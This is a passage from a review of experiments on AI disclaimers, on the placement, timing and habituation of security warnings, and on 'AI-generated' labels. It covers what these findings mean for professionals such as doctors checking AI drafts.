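| Bo and Wan, LSAT | 400 crowdworkers | Verify, as the AI may lack context | Yes, by rereading the question | Better reliance ratio, p = 0.04 |
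| Bo and Wan, jars | The same 400 | The same | Hardly | Ratio not significantly better |
| Spearing | 603 American adults | ChatGPT's own | Only with knowledge of economics | None, moderate evidence |

The explanation that best fits these results is that disclaimers help when people can check the AI's answer. In the two tests with some sign of benefit, people could check it against the question itself or their course notes. The disclaimer didn't detectably help when people had no way to check or there was no error to find. This explanation was made after the fact and relies on two borderline results, so it is a hypothesis to test. If it is correct, a disclaimer should help a lawyer with a case database open more than it helps a doctor whose drafting screen hides the older notes.

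The experiments split by wording in almost the same way. ChatGPT's sentence doesn't include a reason why an answer might be wrong. The Toronto disclaimers include one, that the AI may not know the user's full situation, and an instruction to fit the answer to one's own problem. The reason is still general, but it concerns missing context, which is what is wrong with the ibuprofen draft. Nobody has tested the two wordings on the same task, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the task. The jar results do show that the longer wording isn't enough by itself.

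Placement explains less, since the disclaimers in both Toronto experiments and in Spearing's came after the AI's text, but only the Toronto ones showed signs of working. Prominence doesn't explain the pattern either, because the medical students' warning was prominent and had no detectable effect.

The participants differed in how much they relied on AI to begin with, which affects how much a disclaimer could change. The medical students took little of ChatGPT's advice. The crowdworkers given plain advice followed more than half of the bad advice on the LSAT questions. The computing students said at the outset that they did not much trust chatbots' accuracy (3.15 on average on a scale from 1 to 7), yet they let the tutor talk them out of correct choices. Professionals could differ from all these groups in either direction, since they know more about the subject, have more to lose and have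 less time.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether an effect fades. The classroom study came closest to real work, but it measured the disclaimer's effect on the first question of a single assignment. Spearing's participants finished in about ten minutes. The positive results therefore come from people who had only just encountered the disclaimer in that setting, when a warning should be strongest. Habituation is a less likely explanation for a null result in such short tests, although people who already used ChatGPT could have become used to its disclaimer beforehand.

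### No direct test of frequency or place

A limited search found no trial that randomly assigned people to see a notice once or repeatedly, or to see the same sentence inside or outside the generated text. The review by Blanchard and colleagues includes no such trial either.

The classroom experiment partly tested a one-time message against a repeated one. Before using the tutor, students spent at least 20 seconds on a page they saw once. Some read the tutor's full instructions, others read a summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. The researchers varied this page independently of the disclaimers repeated in the tutor's replies. But the page explained the tutor's purpose and did not warn that it could be wrong, so the comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from that of content.

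The one-time message had no significant effect on marks. Students who read the full instructions gained less confidence in their answers than those who read the unrelated text, and they were more likely to ask the tutor the question in their own words. After reading about the tutor's goals in either version, students expected it to be more helpful, and their opinion of it then fell further once they had used it. An introductory screen that presents an AI tool's purpose alongside its limits could have the same drawback.

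Spearing's first experiment compared a long explanation before the text with a short sentence after it, so it could not isolate the effect of position. Todkar varied position while keeping the wording constant within each subject, and found no significant effect on how much respondents said the disclaimer had influenced them. Every version was attached to the text, so even the banner at the top was an in-output disclaimer. Todkar takes the banner's low score on texts about AI as evidence that people had learned to ignore such banners, but the score was 3.11 against 3.12 with no disclaimer, a difference far too small to support that.

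The missing trial would not have to be very large. Physicians could review drafts with planted errors, as in Biro's simulation. They would all see the same disclaimer, either on the first draft only or on every draft, and either inside the draft or beside it. Suppose one version reduced the share of missed errors from two-thirds to a half. With four planted errors per physician, and if each physician's decisions were independent, two groups of about 34 physicians each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A physician's decisions are not independent, so the trial would need more people, but the same physicians could serve for both comparisons. Repeating the review some weeks later would show whether the difference lasted.

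## Experiments on the placement, timing and repetition of software warnings

Researchers have hardly tested where or how often an AI disclaimer should appear, but they have tested both with security warnings. Most of this work concerns phishing, in which criminals send emails that appear to come from a bank or shop and link to a fake website that collects passwords. Someone reading such an email is in a similar position to the doctor with the ibuprofen draft, because most of the messages she sees are sound, the bad one looks like the rest, and she is busy with something else. But the participants were students, crowdworkers and members of the public, so the results may not hold for professionals working in their own field.

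### Warnings that interrupt the user

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) asked 60 people in Pittsburgh to buy a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay, using their own payment cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a phishing email that seemed to come from the shop. All but two participants followed at least one of the false links. Their browser determined what they saw next.

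| Warning | People in the group | People who entered details on a false site |
|---|---|---|
| None (older browsers) | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small box that did not block the page | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, full-page warning | 20 | 9 |
| Firefox, warning over a dimmed page | 20 | 0 |

The small warning box had no detectable benefit. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was typing by then, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people in this group missed it at least once this way, and two of them missed it both times.

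The small box is the closest of the four conditions to a chatbot's standing notice, because it neither stopped people nor told them what to do. But it is a poor test of interruption alone, since it also came late and gave no advice. The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used rather than at random, and the groups were small. Nine failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate between about 55 and nearly 100 per cent, so the box might have helped some people.

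Both interrupting warnings blocked the page, yet nine Internet Explorer users went on to enter their details and no Firefox user did. Familiarity seems to explain part of the gap. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Many of those Internet Explorer users had probably seen a similar page that the browser showed for the lesser problem of an expired security certificate. Across the experiment, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51), and one participant reported always ignoring such warnings.

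These correlations don't prove that familiarity caused the neglect, but they suggest that a doctor who has seen "can make mistakes" under several chatbots for years may also ignore a more serious notice that looks similar.

The interruption led some people to check. Eleven Firefox users looked again at the web address or the email after seeing the warning. Four Internet Explorer users relied on similar clues and were reassured because the false address looked genuine to them. Like the readers who could not fault the article on tax cuts, they checked but could not recognise what was wrong.

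A phishing warning can also protect people who never read it. Two Internet Explorer users thought the website was broken, so they closed the warning page and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times. They gave away no information. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely and recommend it as a design principle. An AI disclaimer doesn't fail safely, because a doctor who skips the line under the message window still has a finished draft ready to send.

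### A banner or a warning at the suspicious link

Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) ran a better test of placement in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*. They randomly assigned 701 crowdworkers to one of six warning designs or to no warning, and kept the style and wording of the designs as similar as they could. The participants believed they were helping to detect dead links. They logged in to an imitation of Gmail, opened ten emails, three of which contained a phishing link, and reported whether the links worked.

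In two of the designs, the researchers also disabled the suspicious link in the email. Anyone who still wanted to follow it had to click the true web address shown in the warning.

| Warning | Phishing links that people opened |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Banner at the top of the email | 44% |
| At the link, always visible | 34% |
| At the link, on pointing at it | 30% |
| At the link, always visible, original link disabled | 16% |
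| Full page in the browser, after the click | 12% |
| At the link, on pointing at it, original link disabled | 9% |

Moving the warning from the top of the email to the link, with almost nothing else changed, reduced the share from 44 to 34 per cent. Disabling the link had a larger effect, reducing the share from 34 to 16 per cent when the warning was always visible and from 30 to 9 per cent when it appeared only when people pointed at the link. The paper's title emphasises placement, but the larger reductions came from making people use the warning to continue.

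The paper's estimate of the effect of placement looks too high for the same reason. It reports that the odds of a click were 3.26 times as high with the banner as with the warnings at the link. The banner and the always-visible warning at the link differ mainly in placement, and their raw figures give a ratio of about 1.55. The ratio is near 3 only if the comparison includes the designs that disabled the link.

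A notice at the top of a text can prompt readers to look for a problem, but it gives them little help in finding it. People who saw the banner pointed at more of the links than people who saw warnings at the link, and they spent longer on the phishing links, apparently searching for the problem, but they often clicked anyway. Similarly, some of the physicians in Biro's simulation edited a faulty draft but left the error in it.

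The result supports putting a warning about a drug dose beside the dose, but gives much less support to moving a general disclaimer from the margin to the first line of a draft. Even the banner was specific, since it appeared only on fraudulent emails and displayed the true address of the suspicious link. A sentence at the top of every AI draft neither singles out the dangerous drafts nor shows readers what to check, so there is no reason to expect it to match the banner's fall from 77 to 44 per cent.

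Participants in this experiment rated all the designs as barely intrusive, between 1.36 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, although designers sometimes worry that more forceful warnings will annoy people. But each participant saw only three phishing emails in one short session, and a doctor who faces forty such warnings a day may be less patient.

### Before the decision, after it, or after a pause

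Petelka, Zou and Schaub expected a full-page browser warning to come too late, because the user has already decided to open the link by then, but it was the second most effective design. They suspect that their task produced this result. Participants only had to find out whether a link worked, and seeing the warning was enough to do that, so they had no reason to go further. Someone who wanted to pay a bill might have continued past the warning.

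The Pittsburgh shoppers offer some evidence on this point, because they did have a reason to continue. They wanted their orders, and the phishing emails threatened to cancel them. Most of those who saw an interrupting warning after clicking still turned back. The paper reports the share as 79 per cent, although its figures for the separate groups give 30 out of 39, or 77 per cent. A warning can therefore work even after someone has clicked a link, if it blocks the next step.

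A box that opens when the doctor clicks "send" has the same timing, but by then she has read and approved the reply. The shopper learned from the warning that this particular website was false, whereas the doctor would learn only that AI can make mistakes. She already knew that when she approved the reply, so the box would give her little reason to reopen the draft.

Warnings at the link that were visible from the start did not differ significantly in effect from those that appeared when the user pointed at the link. This goes against the common view that a warning must appear suddenly to attract attention. The static warning may have done well because it was already where people were about to click. If so, a fixed mark beside a doubtful sentence could work about as well as one that pops up, and would disturb the reader less.

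Warnings can also make people wait. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues compared delays of two, three, four and five seconds with no delay, and tested each with a disabled and a working link. Another group saw no warnings, which made eleven groups and 1,320 participants in total. Each person judged 15 emails, of which three contained phishing links and one carried a warning by mistake.

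A delay reduced clicks on phishing links, but disabling the link worked better, and doing both worked best. The delay also led people to hover over the links for longer, so at least some people seem to have used the time to look at them.

The mistaken warning makes this experiment more relevant to AI drafts, because it shows a drawback of caution. The restrictions kept people away from the harmless link as well as the dangerous ones. Participants who had to wait were slightly more likely to open the harmless link, which suggests that a pause leaves people a little freer to overrule a mistaken warning. A doctor reviewing AI drafts needs to be able to do this, since most of the drafts she sees are sound.

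The exact rates probably don't carry over to real inboxes. In this follow-up, 71 per cent of participants thought the warnings were a central part of the study, and 59 per cent said they clicked on links because they felt safe in a research study. The comparison between designs is more trustworthy, because these attitudes should have affected all the groups alike.

None of these experiments compared a warning given at the moment of decision with one given days or weeks earlier, the comparison most relevant to a sign-up notice. The longest delay was five seconds, and the warning stayed in view throughout.

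### How quickly attention falls

Repetition brings a different problem, habituation, which is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. The response usually returns in part after a rest, which psychologists call recovery. A single laboratory session can show the decline but not how much of the response returns overnight. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for five days in one experiment and three weeks in another.

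In the first experiment, 15 people aged 19 to 29 from an American university lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days. Each day they looked at 160 images of security warnings and 100 of ordinary software, for three seconds each. They rated how serious each warning was, a task meant mainly to keep them attentive. The scanner measured activity in different parts of the brain, and a camera recorded where they looked.

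Each of the 40 different warnings appeared four times a day. Of these, 20 always looked the same, and the other 20 changed each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom.

Attention fell within each day and over the week. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each warning on the first day, and by the fifth day this had fallen by about a fifth, to 7.35. An earlier account of the same experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues), reports that attention already dropped sharply at the second viewing. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) had found the same early drop in activity in the brain's visual areas.

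Attention partly recovered overnight. When people first saw a warning on a new day, their eyes rested on 0.37 more points than at the last viewing the day before. According to the paper's statistical model, the number of points fell by about 0.25 with each further viewing within a day, or about 0.76 from the first viewing to the fourth. Overnight recovery therefore made up roughly half of the previous day's loss, and the rest accumulated from day to day.

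It is less clear whether recovery weakens over successive days. The eye-tracking data weakly suggest that it does, but the change in brain activity from day to day was not significant. The scans showed recovery in nearly every area examined on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth. Recovery might be greater over a weekend than overnight, but the experiment ended before the weekend.

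The brain's response to warnings seems to weaken with repetition much as its response to other images does. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned 22 people while showing them 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, each six times. Some areas, including one that researchers associate with anticipating unpleasant events, responded more strongly to the warnings, but the response in those areas fell at a similar rate for both kinds of image as they were repeated.

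Activity rose in two parts of a network that is more active when people are not attending to what is in front of them. The researchers interpret this as increased mind wandering, which Dewis and colleagues also proposed as the cause of missed rare targets. Brain activity is only an indirect sign of what people are thinking, and these participants only had to say whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience. Still, if an unchanging notice encourages mind wandering, it is unlikely to restore attention.

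Kirwan and colleagues also contrast warnings with advertising, where the leading theory holds that repetition first makes a message more effective, as people become familiar with it, and only later makes it less effective. They report that research on warnings finds no such early benefit, which counts against the idea that a disclaimer will become more effective if people see it often enough.

These laboratory studies measure attention, not behaviour. People who barely look at a familiar warning could still act on it because they know what it means, just as a driver may only glance at a familiar stop sign and still stop.

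### Three weeks of permission warnings

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues shows that behaviour can decline too. They recruited 134 students to try apps on their own Android phones for three working weeks, and analysed the 102 who completed at least half of the days. Each weekday, the students chose three of ten little-known apps in an online store, installed them and ranked them. The researchers had built the store, though it appeared to be independent.

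Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app would receive. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were clearly unacceptable: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording through the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students not to install an app with any of these four permissions, and said they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Everyone passed a short quiz on the rules before starting.

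The researchers randomly assigned students to a warning that always looked the same or to one that looked different each time. They created 16 versions of the changing warning, half of them animated, and rotated them so that it stayed novel.

| Warning | Dangerous apps refused at the start | Dangerous apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

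With the fixed warning, students ended up accepting nearly half of the dangerous apps, although the researchers had told them not to install any. They saw only 4.7 warnings each weekday on average. The paper's statistical model implies that the odds of refusing a dangerous app halved after about 26 fixed warnings, or between five and six working days. With the changing warning, the odds halved after about 58 warnings, or roughly 12 working days.

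A doctor who reviews forty AI drafts a day would see as many disclaimers in less than two days as the app showed warnings in three weeks (about 71). She would see the 26th before lunch, but the disclaimer may not have lost half its effect by then, because warnings seen close together may wear off at a different rate from warnings spread over a week.

The experiment is also relevant to one-time notices because it began with a quiz in which the students had to prove that they understood the rules. This was more demanding than an ordinary introductory warning. Many students later stopped acting on the rules, but they don't seem to have forgotten which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four dangerous permissions at 6.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and their concern about the harmless ones at 2.0.

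Because the survey listed the permissions, it tested whether students recognised a danger when someone pointed it out, not whether they would have thought of it themselves. The results still suggest that remembering an early notice is not enough. If a hospital tests its doctors on the limits of AI in January, they might answer questions about those limits very well in June but no longer check their drafts.

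A break from the warnings helped here as well, with the odds of refusing a dangerous app about 2.2 times as high when the student saw the warning after a break of a day or more. The evidence is borderline, since a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Vance and colleagues conclude that withholding warnings for a time can make people more responsive to them.

Habituation may not fully explain the decline. Nothing bad ever happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they could have learned that the warning was empty. Students with the changing warning had the same harmless experience and still refused 76 per cent of the dangerous apps at the end, so learned distrust can't explain all of the difference between the groups. It could explain much of the decline of 11 percentage points among students with the changing warning. The distinction hardly matters for the doctor,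 because she also learns from sound drafts that the warning is empty, while she stops noticing the unchanging line.

### Warnings that change their appearance

The changing design avoided about two-thirds of the decline (21 of 32 percentage points), which makes it the most promising result here for anyone who has to repeat a warning. It slowed habituation but did not stop it, and the students were still becoming less careful when the experiment ended. The advantage comes from losing less attention each time, since attention did not recover better overnight in either experiment when warnings changed.

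Bo, Wan and Anderson suggested varying the wording of AI disclaimers, and this experiment gives them some support, although it changed the warning's appearance and not its words. The result also calls for caution because the app warning listed different permissions for every app, so a student who looked at it again found something new. Turning a general disclaimer red or making it jiggle can win back a doctor's attention, but she will find the same sentence as before.

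Vance and colleagues summarise older laboratory studies showing that people can miss new information in a familiar notice. In one, people repeatedly dismissed the same message in quick succession, and when its content changed, only 14 per cent noticed immediately. In another, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third. If a drafting tool used the same grey line for its everyday disclaimer and for an alarm about a drug dose, most doctors might miss the alarm. The general disclaimer could then do harm by training people to ignore the place where a specific warning would later appear.

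Other studies in the same summary suggest that people carry habits from one warning to the next. In one experiment, 81 per cent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56 per cent of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. In another, participants remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and answered new ones the same way, even when the risk was different. When a hospital introduces a disclaimer, its doctors therefore bring habits formed by dismissing thousands of other notices. Most of these studies inferred habituation from behaviour without measuring it, so other causes, such as poor wording, could also have contributed.

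### When every output carries the warning

A one-time notice on the login screen fails because it is no longer visible when the doctor reads the ibuprofen draft. By then she may have seen the repeated line under the message window hundreds of times, so it fails because she no longer notices it. Showing the line less often would help her notice it, but some drafts would appear without it.

Showing the disclaimer less often is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. If the hospital showed it only on drafts that mention a drug, it might still appear on five drafts a day. The students with the fixed warning saw about five a day, and within three weeks they were letting through 45 per cent of the dangerous apps.

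How often a warning is right probably matters as much as how often it appears. A notice on every draft doesn't help readers tell which drafts are faulty, whereas most security warnings flag a suspected threat. The experiments differ in how often their warnings are right more than their results first suggest.

| Warning | What it appeared on | Share of warnings that marked a real threat |
|---|---|---|
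| Egelman, browser warnings | False websites | 100% |
| Petelka (2019), email warnings | Phishing links | 100% |
| Petelka, follow-up with delays | Three phishing links and a harmless one | 75% |
| Vance, app permissions | Every app | 37% |
| General AI disclaimer, if 1 draft in 10 is faulty | Every draft | 10% |

The strongest results come from the experiments at the top of the table, in which every warning was justified. In the first of the two email experiments, repetition even seemed to help. The more warnings people had seen at suspicious links, the less likely they were to click on the next phishing link. They also spent less time examining it, which the researchers interpret as growing reliance on warnings that had proved helpful. Nobody saw more than three warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond after many more.

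The follow-up experiment shows that this confidence can disappear quickly. For safety, the phishing links led to the real companies' websites, so anyone who ignored a warning saw a normal-looking page. In their comments, 131 participants said this had reduced their trust in the warnings or led them to click through later ones. A doctor who checks generated content because of a general disclaimer and finds nothing wrong has much the same experience.

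The app warnings are the nearest equivalent to an AI disclaimer because they appeared on both safe and dangerous apps. They were still far more useful, since they contained the evidence and a student only had to look for one of four phrases she already knew. The ibuprofen disclaimer contains no evidence about the dose, so the doctor has to find that evidence in a two-year-old note. If students stopped looking for familiar phrases, there is little reason to expect a fixed general notice to keep professionals doing a much harder check.

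Higher stakes and greater expertise could slow the decline among doctors. A doctor has a duty to her patient and may face a complaint if she gets it wrong, whereas the students risked some course credit at most. She also knows far more about drugs than they knew about software. But clinicians already suffer from alert fatigue, which means they see so many automated alerts that they begin to dismiss them without proper consideration. An AI disclaimer would compete for the doctor's attention with warnings about allergies and drug interactions, and it would be less specific than most of them.

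Acting safely after a warning is also harder for the doctor than for people in a phishing experiment, who can close the page or pick another app with almost no effort. She can't protect her patient by closing the draft, because the patient still needs an answer. Even if the warning holds her attention, she has to check the reply or write her own.

Security researchers have looked for ways to show a warning only to people who need it. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes a design in which users must first say which website they think a link leads to, by choosing it from a list, typing it or highlighting part of the address. Only those who answer wrongly see a warning, so it stays rare and always follows a real mistake. A drafting tool could ask the doctor which painkillers are safe for this patient before it shows the reply, but it could detect a wrong answer only if it had information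 about the kidney disease.

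## Experiments on labels that say a text was written by AI

An AI label could make readers more careful if they already distrust AI, even though it doesn't warn them about accuracy. As with disclaimers, a label may change what readers believe, whether they check the text or what they do with it, without changing all three. Most label experiments measure belief, usually with rating scales.

### Physicians who received the same advice under two labels

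The best evidence from professionals is an experiment on chest X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

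Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower on a 7-point scale when they believed it came from AI (p = 0.001). The rating combined their agreement with the findings, how useful they found them, their trust in the source and their willingness to consult it again. Among the other physicians the difference was 0.22 points and not statistically significant.

The radiologists' lower opinion of AI did not detectably change their diagnoses. Radiologists performed about 40 per cent better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 per cent better. The harm from wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two labels in either group (p = 0.39 for radiologists and 0.11 for the others).

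Many physicians followed the wrong advice. Of the radiologists, 28 per cent accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28 per cent rejected both, which implies that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice overall. The same calculation gives 62 per cent for the other physicians. Any rejection of a wrong suggestion counted as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong, so these figures measure reliance more than diagnostic skill.

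Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what physicians thought. A radiologist may feel she ought to sound sceptical of AI. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals allow the odds of a correct diagnosis to differ between the labels by a factor of about two.

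The labels also described both CHEST-AI and Dr Johnson as performing on par with experts in the field, which is nearly the opposite of a disclaimer. The experiment compared these two named sources and had no group without a label, so it can't show what adding a bare "AI response" label would do.

Even the lower rating of advice labelled as AI may not be consistent. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a similar experiment in which all the advice was correct, physicians rated advice labelled as AI more highly than advice labelled as human.

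### Small effects on belief among the public

Members of the public usually rate a text slightly lower when it has an AI label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which people read four short online exchanges. In each exchange, a patient asked for medical advice, on subjects such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, an AI chatbot or both. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230 British adults.

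In the first experiment, participants rated the advice as 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they thought AI had written it. The second experiment confirmed this and found that participants were also less willing to follow AI advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Those who had read "AI" advice saved it almost as often as those who had read "physician" advice (18.5 per cent compared with 19.3 per cent). Saving a link may show only curiosity, and nobody had to act on the advice. But a hospital that relied on the ratings alone would have expected much less interest in the AI service.

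*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news headlines, written by journalists or by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, labelling all the ChatGPT headlines as AI-generated lowered their rated accuracy by 0.21 points on a 6-point scale. Overall, the AI label had about a third of the effect of a "False" label (2.66 against 9.33 percentage points).

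Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the journalists' versions of the same stories. The label therefore roughly cancelled the advantage ChatGPT's headlines got from fluent wording. The benefit is modest, and it depends on readers lowering their opinion by about the right amount for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read an article on universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a 5-point scale than readers who saw no label, and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. Support for the policy did not differ between the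 two groups.

Familiarity with AI seems to weaken the label's effect. Before showing participants the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of them a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. They expected the explanation to strengthen the reaction to the label, but it weakened the reaction by 0.16 points. If the groups were equal in size, the label's effect was about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. A lawyer who now uses generative AI every day may react to a label even less than the participants who had just read the explanation.

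*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested influence more directly by measuring opinions before and after participants read a message. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and others were not told who wrote it.

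The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Support after reading was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' influence. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

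Unlike Wang's readers, these participants did not rate the labelled text as significantly less accurate. The word "expert" in the label may have offset any distrust of AI. The researchers had also corrected known factual errors in the messages by hand, so being persuaded was not a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a label would help readers resist a false argument.

### A lower rating does not show that anyone checked

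The table sets what people thought of the labelled text beside what they did or intended to do with it.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief | Use or intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | Radiologists rated "AI" advice lower | No significant difference in diagnoses |
| Reis and colleagues | 2,280 members of the public | "AI" advice rated less reliable | Less willing to follow it, but as many saved the link |
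| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 members of the public | Headlines rated slightly less accurate | Smaller fall in willingness to share, not significant by itself |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | Article rated slightly less accurate | Support for the policy unchanged |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | No significant difference | Change in opinion not significantly different |

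The table gives no evidence that people who rate a labelled text as less trustworthy have checked it more carefully. The experiments did not compare how often readers consulted another source. Gaube's physicians could check each X-ray by enlarging it and adjusting its contrast, but the analysis covered only their ratings and diagnoses. If the radiologists looked harder at the "AI" cases, this did not detectably help them reject the wrong advice.

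Other research has found similar results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated the source of advice as less competent when they learned it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, compares experts with novices. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted AI less than novices did or considered it less helpful. But of the 11 that measured behaviour, four found that experts followed AI less often, and seven found no clear relationship between expertise and following AI.

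A later review with almost the same title, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 11 studies that recorded clinicians' attitudes to AI before they used it. None tested whether those attitudes affected how well the clinicians performed, so the studies don't show whether sceptics make fewer mistakes.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to reviewing a draft. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science, 80 per cent of them students, to edit summaries of published papers for an imaginary conference. Some received the original summaries and others received versions by GPT-4o. Within each group, the researchers told only some participants where the text came from. Everyone had an excerpt of the research beside the text and could earn 15 dollars if reviewers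 accepted their edited version.

Participants who did not know the source made fewer changes to the AI summaries than to the human ones, apparently because the AI summaries were easier to read. When participants knew the source, they edited both kinds by similar amounts, mainly because they changed the human summaries less. Knowing that AI had written a summary had only a minor effect on how much they edited it, so the similar amounts are not good evidence that the label made them more careful with AI text.

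In interviews, participants said they felt more accountable when they knew the source, whether it was human or AI. The experiment can't show whether this led them to compare the summary with the research, because the summaries contained no planted errors and many of the changes concerned style. A label might similarly lead a lawyer to polish an AI memo without looking up the cases it cites.

### Correct text loses credibility too

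Without labels, participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, so they could partly tell them apart. The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, readers raised their standard for believing a headline without becoming better at spotting false ones.

Labels do the most harm when the text is right and useful. A doctor had checked all the medical advice that Reis and colleagues used, so participants who became less willing to follow it were discounting sound advice. A patient who ignores advice about a colonoscopy because a label says AI helped to write it may be worse off than if they had not seen the label.

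Participants rated advice attributed to both AI and a physician as no more reliable than advice attributed to AI alone. Some patients may therefore discount messages with UC San Diego Health's label, even though the label names the physician who reviewed them.

Altay and Gilardi had more success when they explained what the person had done. In their second experiment, they told some participants that "AI-generated" meant that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources, and AI had written a first draft. The label had no significant effect on these participants' ratings. It lowered ratings among participants who were told that AI had done everything, and by about as much among those who got no definition. Unless told otherwise, people seem to assume that nobody supervised the AI.

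A colleague who learns that a lawyer supervised an AI draft may read it less critically. That helps if the draft is correct, but lawyers and doctors who supervise a draft can leave its errors in place, as most of the physicians in Biro's simulation did.

Readers also judge labelled text by what they already expect to be true. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants judged advice from a nurse to be more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but the difference was modest compared with the effect of whether the advice seemed intuitive. The ibuprofen draft recommends a common painkiller for a sore knee, as most readers would expect. A correct reply telling the patient to avoid ibuprofen might arouse more suspicion.

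### When only some texts carry a label

Labels may also make people trust unlabelled text more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues first tested this with fact-checkers' warnings on news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They showed 5,271 American crowdworkers 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the word "disputed" on six of the false headlines. The warnings lowered the rated accuracy of those six by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised that of the unmarked headlines, both true and false, by 0.011.

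Readers have some reason to trust headlines more when they carry no warning. In the group with warnings, 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines were true, compared with 12 of the 24 headlines overall, so the absence of a warning was evidence of truth. The harm is that the six false headlines without a warning also gained credibility.

A second experiment, with 1,568 crowdworkers, used a more conspicuous stamp with the word "FALSE" and found larger effects. Participants who saw no stamps would have considered sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Those who saw stamps would have considered sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones. When the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE", unstamped headlines no longer benefited, because readers could now see that nobody had checked them.

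AI labels have not produced the same effect so far. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, seeing labelled headlines changed participants' ratings of unlabelled ones by only 0.04 points on a 6-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11). Readers can take a missing "FALSE" stamp to mean that a fact-checker approved the headline, but a missing AI label suggests at most that a person wrote it, which is weaker evidence that it is true.

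The implied truth effect is therefore a greater danger for specific warnings than for AI labels. If a drafting tool marked doubtful drug doses, a doctor might assume that it had checked everything else. But AI labels could mislead people about authorship. California's labelling rule exempts AI-generated messages that a clinician has reviewed, so a patient who has seen labels on some messages might assume that her doctor wrote the others.

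### The person who opened the tool and the colleague who reads the text later

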